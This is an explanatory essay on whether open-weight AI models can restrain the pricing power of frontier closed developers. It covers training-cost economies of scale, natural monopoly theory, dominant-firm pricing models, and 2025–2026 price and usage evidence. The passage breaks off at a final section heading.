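# Economists on whether open-weight models can offset economies of scale in AI markets

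## Why might training costs leave room for only a few AI developers?

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large AI models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Training a leading model costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, but using it to answer one more question costs very little. Railways, power grids and telephone networks had a similar mix of costs, and governments eventually regulated them as monopolies. Economists and legal scholars now ask whether the same will happen with AI. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone may download and run, could counter monopoly power by giving buyers a cheap alternative if the largest developers raised their prices.

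How much that alternative matters depends on how strongly the market would tend towards a few developers without it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes that tendency in detail. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra works on science and technology studies at Cornell.

### What it costs to make a model and to run one

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. Pre-training creates the foundation model from vast quantities of data, and the developer pays for it before selling anything. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use. It costs much less, but the cost recurs for each new area of application, and the customer often supplies the most valuable input. For instance, a healthcare provider that wants to build a model into its operations already holds the treatment records to tune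 it on. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Developers usually price it per million tokens, which are small pieces of text.

Korinek and Vipra give an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output from GPT-4o, a price they took to be close to the cost of producing them. At that price, the money spent on training Gemini Ultra would have paid for 13 trillion tokens.

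Training costs produce economies of scale because a firm that sells more can spread them over more output. They also produce economies of scope because the same model can edit prose, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a firm can spread the cost of training it across many lines of business.

Most of the cost of training a model is for computing power, or "compute". Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that predict how much a model improves with more training compute. These matter to economists because they make spending less risky. A firm that can roughly forecast how much its model will improve with ten times the compute finds it easier to commit the money, and so do its rivals.

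Data is a more disputed barrier. Korinek and Vipra point out that high-quality public text is running short and that many websites now block the programs that collect it (one count found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's). Companies with their own stores of email, video and search data therefore have an edge. Abbott and Marar (2026) disagree in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, arguing that developers can get training data free or buy it in a thriving market, so access to data does not currently keep anyone out. Developers can also generate synthetic data, but that takes compute, so it partly replaces a shortage of data with a shortage of compute.

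Few engineers know how to build a frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given time), and it takes years to train more. These engineers prefer employers with plenty of chips and other good engineers, so an entrant usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading developers.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1. If one firm sells a billion units of a million tokens each, it spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on serving, for an average cost of $2 a unit. If two firms split the same sales equally, each spends $1 billion training its own model and $500 million serving its customers, for an average cost of $3 a unit. Customers get the same amount of output, but the industry spends an extra $1 billion on a second model.

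Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more. This condition, called subadditivity, means that C(Q) is less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for any two smaller quantities that add up to Q, where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* recounts that Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook used a simpler test, which requires average cost to keep falling over the relevant range of demand. The illustration passes both tests.

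It also shows why competition may not last. If the two models are close substitutes, the firms will undercut each other until the price reaches $1, the cost of serving one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At $1, each firm covers its serving costs but recovers none of the billion dollars it spent on training. A second firm that foresees this will stay out, and one that has already entered will need patient investors. The surviving firm needs $2 a unit to break even and, with no rival left, can charge more.

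Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, applied this reasoning to AI before ChatGPT existed. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania argued that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects very strong. In those cases, Narechania favoured the public oversight that governments had imposed on railways and telephone companies. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman extended the concern to the whole AI supply chain in a later article.

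Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that high training costs are weak evidence of a natural monopoly on their own. They compare AI with a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. This comparison fits AI poorly, because a trained model has no capacity limit of its own and its developer can copy it onto as many chips as it can obtain.

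Their other point, that what matters is the size of training costs relative to the market, is stronger. They estimate that around 2025 OpenAI spent roughly $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving, against more than $10 billion of revenue. Under the definition above, one firm would spend $6 billion and two firms sharing the same output would spend $7 billion, or 17% more, compared with 50% more in the round-number illustration. Both cases are strictly natural monopolies, because a second model duplicates the training cost, however small. But buyers might gladly accept the extra 17% in exchange for a choice of supplier.

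### From GPT-4's lead to sixteen rivals

Korinek and Vipra changed their account as the market changed. When Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of almost all other models. They saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models and expected lively competition only behind the frontier, where open models already competed. They noted that a single producer would in principle be efficient, since it would avoid duplicate training runs, but would also hold a great deal of market power. They also made a prediction that has held up well, that computing costs at the time were too low to deter entrants for long and the serious barrier would come with larger models.

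Fourteen months later the lead had gone. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts these votes into scores like chess ratings. OpenAI's best model stood 37 points above Google's, which meant users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time, compared with 58% against the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 was good enough for third place. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and the leading developers' prices seemed barely to cover their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra called this close to Bertrand competition.

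Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and by the time rivals passed it, OpenAI's own newest model was 154 points above the original, enough to win about 71% of comparisons. A ranking based on votes on everyday requests may also overstate how good the followers' models are. According to the summary of a talk by Korinek in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, some Chinese models may have ranked higher than they deserved because their developers had tuned them for chat. The two-firm illustration also predicts prices close to variable cost until one firm gives up, so such prices are evidence that firms are competing hard, but not that they can afford to.

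xAI's rise is better evidence, because it shows an outsider reaching the frontier quickly. It also shows the price of admission. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend the necessary amounts, which is a short list of people.

They therefore kept the warning but applied it to the future. The November 2024 abstract describes "fierce competition" in a market that may later tend towards greater concentration. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, added the possibility of "natural monopolies in the future".

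### Whether costs or the market grow faster

They still worried because training costs might grow faster than the industry's profits. The number of developers a market can support depends on how many firms' training costs its profits can cover. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry earns $12 billion a year after paying for inference but before paying for training, and that a frontier model costs $1 billion to train. Twelve firms can share that profit and break even. If the profit doubles every year while the training cost triples, the industry has $24 billion in the second year to cover $3 billion per firm, which leaves room for eight firms. In the third year, it has $48 billion to cover $9 billion per firm, which leaves room for five. By the sixth year there is room for only one, although the industry's profit has grown 32-fold.

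If the two growth rates were swapped, the number of firms would rise from 12 to 18 to 27. The real number would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the industry's total profit doesn't depend on how many firms share it, and more firms usually means lower prices. Korinek and Vipra wrote that it was unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster.

Spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and simple extrapolation implied that a single model would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. In a November 2024 talk, Korinek projected from the same trend that a model would cost $10 billion in 2026.

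As far as outsiders can tell, individual training runs have not become that expensive. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run on record using estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. As of July 2026, that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which implies that the cost about doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and the compute used to train frontier language models fivefold. Both estimates of cost growth come from Epoch AI's data, and the gap between them shows that people outside the companies know these costs only roughly.

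The cost of a single training run also understates what a developer must spend to remain competitive. Korinek and Vipra warned that such estimates usually leave out the trial runs that come before the final one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That sum includes the cost of serving customers, so it overstates the fixed cost. A frontier developer's fixed cost probably lies between the cost of a single run and that sum, but the range is so wide that any count of viable firms is a rough guess.

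Revenue has so far kept up with training costs, at least for the leading developers. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since passing $1 billion, about as fast as those costs. Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025. But revenue growth doesn't show that either company is profitable, and growth at the two most successful sellers is little evidence of whether a fifth or sixth developer can cover its costs.

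Training costs and AI revenue can't keep growing at their current rates for long. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and no industry can grow faster than the economy indefinitely. If training costs level off first, there will be room for more developers, but if revenue does, some current developers will have built more capacity than they can sell.

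This argument applies only to firms that insist on being at the frontier, because matching last year's model is far cheaper. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the training cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. They note that GPT-4 cost at least $100 million, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5 million for V3, a better model released in late 2024. They acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible, but later imitators need not repeat that research.

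### How a lead could become permanent

Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market might "tip", as the markets for search engines and social networks did. Those markets had years of crowded competition and heavy losses before one or a few firms took most of the business and began to earn monopoly profits. Investors accepted the losses because each hoped to own the survivor. The markets tipped because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and user inertia.

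AI has the same economies of scale as earlier digital platforms, but its network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join, are much weaker. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, whereas a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when someone else joins. Inertia also carries over to AI, since people stick with the assistant they know and a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second.

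User data is the hardest of the four to judge. More users generate more conversations, which a developer can use to improve the model and so attract more users. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that this feedback need not entrench the leader, because the result depends on how quickly the returns to extra data diminish. Suppose that a model's shortfall from perfect quality halves whenever its developer's stock of user data doubles, and that the leader has ten times as much data as a follower. If the leader starts 1 point short of perfection and the follower 10, doubling both stocks reduces the shortfalls to half a point and 5 points. The leader's advantage falls from 9 points to 4.5, even though it collected ten times as much new data. If returns diminished more slowly, the leader could hold or extend its lead. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, also stresses that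 market power depends on whether firms can trade data with one another, since a newcomer that can buy data has less need to accumulate it from users.

Korinek and Vipra accept Gans's point and add that user data is not the main source of improvement. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that developers now make progress mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, so well-built practice environments matter more than having many users.

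The fifth force, which has no counterpart among the older platforms, is that developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the laboratory with the best internal model may build the next one faster than its rivals. Korinek and Vipra call this the "intelligence feedback loop". Their evidence in 2024 was modest; Google had said that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. They argued that if further progress did not become harder too quickly, the leading laboratory could pull steadily further ahead, and a model able to improve itself without human help could turn a small lead into a large monopoly.

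In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company's core strategy is "closing the loop" and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is good evidence of what a leading developer believes, but it is less clear whether the loop concentrates the market. Several laboratories are trying to close it at once, and if they succeed at about the same time, they may all speed up without any of them getting far ahead.

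## How could free model weights restrain the largest developers, and who pays to train them?

In the examples so far, every competitor has had to pay to train its own model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other firms can sell that model's output without training a model themselves.

### From free weights to a price cap

Meta released the weights of its Muse Spark Open model in October 2026. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), lists seven platforms that offered the model to software developers from the first day, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. Such companies, called inference providers, run models on their own or rented computers and sell the output. They pay for chips, electricity and engineers, but Meta paid for the training.

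Since these firms all run the same weights, customers lose little by switching between them, and a provider that charges much more than the cost of computing will lose business to one that doesn't. This is Bertrand competition again, but here it can last, because no inference provider has a billion-dollar training bill to recover. A closed developer with a better model can then charge at most the open model's price plus whatever buyers will pay for the extra quality, since above that they are better off with the open model.

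The licence can weaken this effect. Meta offers Muse Spark Open on "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but evidently not all, use it for free. If a licence required inference providers to pay 50 cents per million tokens, they would pass the fee on to their customers, and closed developers could then charge 50 cents more.

Economists usually analyse markets like this with the model of a dominant firm and a competitive fringe. The fringe consists of small suppliers who take the price as given and sell whatever is profitable at that price. The dominant firm works out how much demand they will leave unserved at each price, and acts as a monopolist over the remainder. Its markup is then

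(P − c) / P = S / (E + (1 − S) × F)

where P is the price, c the dominant firm's marginal cost and S its market share. E is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and F is the percentage by which the fringe's supply grows. If the dominant firm has half the market, E is 1 and F is 2, its markup is 25% of the price. If F is 18, the markup is only 5%.

In mining or farming, F (how strongly small producers' output responds to price) is often modest because their costs rise as they expand. Inference providers can copy the weights for free and rent more chips, so F is very large as long as chips are available. If they sold exactly what the closed developer sells, its markup would almost disappear. Any earnings above cost must therefore come from the closed developer having a better model. The textbook version leaves this out because it assumes identical products.

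AI also differs in that the fringe can't make its own product. Inference providers depend on others to train and release models. If releases stopped, existing weights would stay in circulation because nobody can recall them, but each new closed model would widen the quality gap and raise the price its developer could charge.

In their 2023 forecast, Vipra and Korinek reversed these roles, with the leaders setting the price and everyone else competing for the remaining demand. That was reasonable when open models were far behind, but it does little to explain how a good open model limits the price of the best closed one.

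### Lower prices, fewer closed developers

Suppose again that training costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1, whether the model is open or closed. If buyers value the closed model's extra quality at $4 per million tokens, its developer can charge at most $5. That leaves $4 after serving costs, so the developer must sell 250 million units of a million tokens each to recover the training cost. If the open model improves until the gap is worth only $1, the developer can charge at most $2 and must sell a billion units.

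In a market of a billion units, at most four closed developers could break even in the first case, and only if they didn't undercut one another. In the second case only one could, and if the gap shrank to 50 cents, none could. Better open models have lowered both the price and the number of closed developers. Buyers are still better off, because without an open model the last surviving developer could charge far more than the $2 it needs to break even. The number of closed developers is therefore a poor measure of market power when open models are close behind.

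John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, made the general argument in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Sutton asked how far prices fall when another firm enters a market, and called this the toughness of price competition. Fewer firms will sink money into entering if they expect a price war than if they expect a cartel or an informal agreement to keep prices up, so high concentration can result from fierce competition.

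Sutton also studied industries where firms win customers by spending more on advertising or research. A bigger market in these industries may not support more firms, because the leaders respond to growth by spending more. Frontier training looks like this kind of spending. A developer that sees open models catching up can train a larger model to restore its lead, which raises the fixed cost the next entrant has to match.

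The premium for quality is also temporary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December. A developer selling a billion units a year sells about 250 million in that time. If the quality gap were worth $4 per unit, the developer would recover its training cost just as an open model caught up. Customers don't all switch immediately, so the developer has longer than that to recover the cost, but a shorter lag makes training harder to pay for.

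### Which buyers gain

These calculations assume that all buyers value quality equally. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin drop that assumption in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025). In their model, each user has many tasks, some trivial and some worth hours of work, and the seller can't see what mix of tasks a user has. They show that, under their assumptions about how tokens produce value, a single number can summarise that mix, roughly the user's overall demand for computing. The seller can then offer a menu of plans with different token budgets and let each user choose one.

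In TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) explains how competition from open-source models affects a closed seller's prices. In his account, users with little at stake move to the cheap open model, and those with a lot at stake stay with the premium one. Users in the middle might leave or split their work between the two, so the closed seller does best by lowering prices for them.

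A law firm that needs the best available model may therefore get little help from open weights. A second closed developer of similar quality would help it, but the worked example suggests that open models can make such a developer harder to sustain. However, the economic model has only one proprietary leader, while for now several closed developers are competing for the law firm's business.

### Why give a model away?

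Korinek and Vipra regard zero as the ideal price for a trained model. The weights are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, so charging for them would exclude people who could have benefited at no extra cost. (Running the model is different, since a chip that serves one customer can't serve another at the same time.) Free weights also let researchers and other companies build on the model. But a price of zero doesn't help cover the cost of training. Vipra and Korinek had warned in 2023 that even if open models caught up, they could keep growing only if someone recovered the cost of computing.

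According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta had two reasons for paying that cost. It earned its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its main business and, if anything, helped the people who make content for its platforms. Meta was also late, and because the first Llama, in February 2023, was clearly below the frontier, releasing it openly was the only way for Meta to matter in the market. Meta still protected itself against other social networks by excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users from the licence.

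Neither reason requires Meta to publish its best models, and in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was again arguing for open models, now as a way for the United States to compete with China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In October Meta released the open-weight Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta also now sells developers access to its models, which it used to say was not its business.

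Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, can earn money from open weights more directly, by selling the computing that runs them. When it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it charged overseas developers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Once the weights were public, any other host could compete with it. If Alibaba sold only hosting, competition would push its margin towards zero and leave nothing for training. It needs customers who will pay extra for support or for having the model where they already keep their data, or who will also buy other cloud services.

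In November Alibaba released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Alibaba charges $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max. Closing the weights kept other hosts from selling the same model, but Alibaba evidently still faced competition from other models.

Other companies gain from open models without selling them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that the chipmaker Nvidia benefits when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks Chinese industrial policy probably supports the country's open-model laboratories too, but acknowledges that outsiders can't tell how much.

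The mix of companies releasing open-weight models has changed considerably. In a timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), Meta made four of the eight from 2023 and 2024, and the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek made two each. Chinese companies made eight of the nine between January 2025 and July 2026, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta has since returned to releasing open weights, and Raschka's comparison also includes Amazon's open-weight model Ergo. The best models remain closed. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking on 1 September 2026, and open models the next four.

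### Estimating the return on openness

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to estimate what developers gain from being open. They study 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. Every model in the sample has public weights, so they measure degrees of openness. They average each model's scores for its weights, licence, training data and architecture, and for how freely others can fine-tune and run it. They measure adoption by counting the developers who built on each model each month on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

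Their economic model has two stages. The owner chooses how open to make a model, and outside developers then choose which model to build on. More openness attracts more developers, to whom the owner can sell services now. Those developers also produce bug reports, tuning methods and data that help the owner improve its next model. Against this, rivals find an open model easier to copy. An owner acting in its own interest opens up until the extra cost equals the extra benefit:

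marginal cost of openness = φ × short-run gain + ν × long-run gain

Here φ is the value of an additional adopter today, and ν is the value of a better model in the future. Jamison and Yu first find the cost curve that best fits the owners' observed choices, then estimate φ and ν from 324 monthly observations. They conclude that short-term benefits cover less than half the cost of openness, so expectations about the future must account for the rest. When they estimate φ separately for four of the owners, only Qwen has a statistically significant short-run return, which makes sense for a company with a cloud business.

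Jamison and Yu infer the "cost" in this result rather than taking it from spending records. They assume that each owner chose the level of openness that was best for itself, so any motive they left out, such as weakening a rival or pleasing a government, could show up as long-run value. They also had to set φ at 2.5 to fit the cost curve, but then estimated it at 0.03. When they repeated the procedure to reconcile the two values, it did not converge. The exact share therefore deserves little weight.

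The evidence that adopters improve the next model is also thin. Jamison and Yu estimate that a hundred more developers raise its quality by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the median score in their sample was 0.17. That would be a large effect, but the estimate is based on 62 pairs of successive models from a few companies.

The study compares more and less open versions of the same model, so training costs cancel out of its calculation. Even if short-term benefits covered the full cost of openness, they might not pay for any of the training. The study helps explain why a company would give away a model it already has, which is easier to explain than why it would train one to give away.

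Jamison and Yu's findings on quality matter more for the price cap. Openness attracts fewer additional developers as a model gets better, and by their estimates the effect reaches zero at a quality score of 0.43, below the 0.575 scored by the best model in their sample. They also find that owners tend to be less open as their models approach the frontier. Meta's and Alibaba's decisions in late 2026 fit this pattern. This is a problem for buyers who count on open weights to restrain the leaders, because the companies best able to close the quality gap have the most to gain from selling access instead of releasing weights.

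### Do open releases cut the money for research?

Artzi's main worry is who will pay to train open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Closed laboratories have accused open developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, Artzi writes, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Cheap copies would then reduce the profits that finance the originals. In a theoretical model by Xu and co-authors, which Jamison and Yu cite, investment could fall in a similar way.

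Artzi does not oppose open models, and notes that some people doubt the accusations on grounds of timing and technical effectiveness. Earlier evidence was also mixed. Vipra and Korinek describe a leaked 2023 memo in which a Google engineer claimed that small models trained on the outputs of frontier models could approach the frontier models' abilities. Later research found that such imitations did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals.

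In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, are the first large market where customers keep paying much more for the best model. Lambert says $2,000 a month would be worth paying. If so, open models take the cheaper work while closed laboratories keep their most profitable customers. Lambert also expects the price of hosting open models to fall to commodity levels, and thinks open developers may be the ones who run out of revenue for research.

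Lower profits also don't necessarily weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose buyers would pay $10 per million tokens for the current closed model and $13 for its successor. A developer with no competition gains $3 per million tokens by training the successor. Now suppose an open model matches the current one. The closed developer can charge only the $1 cost of computing if it stands still, but $4 if it trains the successor, again gaining $3. However, it keeps that gain only until an open model catches up again, while a developer without competition can keep it indefinitely. The damage open releases do to research funding therefore depends heavily on how quickly they follow closed ones, and distillation could help them follow sooner.

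If Lambert is right that open developers will struggle to fund their research, commercial pressure alone might lengthen the lag. Artzi thinks China could prevent that by continuing to fund them. The restraint on American developers' prices would then depend partly on how long the Chinese government considered the spending worthwhile.

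## What do prices and usage show so far?

If open models hold down closed developers' prices, some sign of it should appear in what buyers pay and which models they use. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one interface. Switching models there takes little technical effort, and OpenRouter publishes each model's price and usage. It handled just under 1% of the inference market in 2025. Its customers are not typical buyers of AI, since they are mostly app developers, many at start-ups, and nearly half of their tokens went to programming.

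### A large discount and a small share

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's figures with records of how firms used models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. During 2025 the number of model creators on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of inference providers from 27 to 90. Most of the newcomers worked with open weights. By December, 75 of the 85 creators were releasing open models, while the number of closed developers had stayed at ten since April.

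To compare prices at equal quality, Demirer and colleagues estimated how a model's price varied with its benchmark score and with whether its weights were open. Openness lowered the natural logarithm of the price by about 2, which means an open model cost about 87% less than a closed model with the same score. In a 2026 follow-up article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the discount at about 90%.

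Closed models still processed most of the tokens. Weekly figures from Demirer and colleagues show the open share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December, although their introduction says it stayed below 30%. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI promoted as a fast and cheap model for programmers.

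Customers adopted new models quickly. None of the ten most-used models in December had been on the market in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. But much of this turnover was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other developers' models barely changed. Usage was also concentrated within each kind of work. In programming, health and marketing, it was about as concentrated as in a market split equally between two or three firms.

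The Azure records, which end in June 2025, show even less mixing of models. Just over half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so the pattern is better evidence of habit than of a preference for closed models.

Demirer and colleagues also measured how customers respond to price by comparing hosts of the same open model from day to day. When a host cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by about 11%, an elasticity of 1.11. This response is far weaker than Bertrand competition between companies running identical weights would produce.

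Differences in service explain part of this. In about 14% of the observations, a host took more than five times as long to begin answering as the fastest host of the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured hosts in late 2025, also found large differences in speed, the length of text they accept and how they handle errors. Competition among hosts is therefore weaker than in textbook models, but still strong enough to keep open models cheap. The elasticity does not measure how many customers would leave a closed model for an open one.

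### How a price gap became $24.8 billion

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to estimate the value of the open models that buyers were passing up. Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They found that open models averaged 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 4% of its revenue between May and September 2025, because closed models cost about six times as much per token. They attributed much of the price gap to competition among hosts. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

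The difference in measured quality was much smaller. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. On average, open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

To estimate the possible savings, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that cost more than an open model with better benchmark scores. They then simulated moving all usage of those closed models to the better open ones. Customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what they spent there, depending on how the simulation matched the models.

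Nagle and Yue estimated savings for the whole market using a forecast by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that buyers would spend $35.1 billion on inference in 2025. At roughly 70%, the middle of their range of savings rates, buyers would save $24.8 billion. The estimate runs from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion across the full range of rates and other estimates of the market's size, based on Google's token volumes and OpenAI's revenue.

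This last step applies a result from less than 1% of the market to all of it. Nagle and Yue argue that the resulting estimate is conservative, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a platform built for trying alternatives and are probably more open to them than other buyers. But other buyers may also have better reasons to refuse them. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that banks, hospitals and public agencies need a supplier that will document how it handles their data and accept legal liability.

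The estimate also counts the whole price difference as a saving, which is right only if nothing but price and benchmark scores matters to buyers. Suppose a company spends $100 on a closed model and could buy the same number of tokens from an open one for $16, an apparent saving of $84. If switching takes $20 of engineers' time and the closed model's reliability is worth $40 to the company, the real saving is $24. If the reliability is worth $70, the company would lose $6 by switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and their possible reasons for staying include switching costs, trust in a brand and wariness of foreign models. They can't separate these reasons with their data, so the $24.8 billion is better read as the extra amount buyers spend on closed models for all the reasons that benchmarks don't measure, including inertia.

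Benchmarks leave out some differences in quality. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, cites a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, a much larger gap than in their general scores. But quality is probably not the main obstacle to using open models. In a survey of developers for Mozilla, 17% named poor performance as a challenge with open models, compared with 27% for the cost of computing and 26% for security, privacy or legal compliance.

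Prices per token can also exaggerate the saving, because some models need more tokens to do the same work. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, gives the example of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its tokens cost roughly half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it used about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, about twice as many as the median model, and completing the tests cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

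Even a correct estimate would not measure economic waste. If open models take less computing to run, some of the money would be a real saving, but the rest would move from closed developers to their customers.

### Buyers moved in 2026

The 2025 figures are consistent with two accounts of the market. In one, open models hardly restrain closed developers, because customers won't switch even to save 80% or 90%. In the other, open models already hold down closed developers' prices, which a competitive fringe can do while selling very little.

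By mid-2026, usage data had greatly weakened the argument that customers won't switch models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of January 2026 and only 23% in a week of July. The other 77% included closed models from other developers as well as open models. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, counted only models that could be classified as open or closed, and put the open share at 69% in early June. Mozilla reports that eight of the top ten models by tokens in OpenRouter's August rankings had open weights, and that Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Taboga also cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

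Usage of the four companies' closed models grew from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion over the same six months, while total usage rose from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion. Open models accounted for most of the new usage, but existing customers did not leave closed models in large numbers.

The change doesn't seem to come from open models getting closer to the frontier. According to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's index on 1 September 2026, and Epoch AI put the average lag at about four months. Raschka's figure of 93 days for early December is almost exactly the 13 weeks Nagle and Yue found in early 2025. These estimates use different tests, but none is evidence that the lag has shrunk much since.

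More likely, open models became good enough for more kinds of work, even though the best closed models stayed just as far ahead. Most OpenRouter customers had never used the best models. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, at least 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index where the leader scored above 0.7. Even customers with legal tasks paid an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens.

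The discount on open models has narrowed at the top of the market. Mozilla puts the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's, a much smaller saving than the averages for 2025. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price.

Open models' share of tokens also overstates how much spending has moved to them. If open models have 69% of the tokens and closed models still cost six times as much per token, open models account for only about 27% of spending. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four measures that a competition authority might use: revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic. Thomas, a legal scholar at the University of Tübingen, finds that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get.

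The four measures give different results because each has different flaws. Revenue excludes companies that run open models on their own computers, since they pay nobody for the output. Token counts give a routine translation the same weight as an expensive piece of programming. Downloads don't show how often anyone runs a model, and closed models have none. Web traffic includes people who visit a chatbot's site but not software that calls a model directly. Thomas concludes that where market shares can't be measured properly, authorities have to assess competition by its effects. The most important effect here is on closed developers' prices.

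### Have closed developers responded on price?

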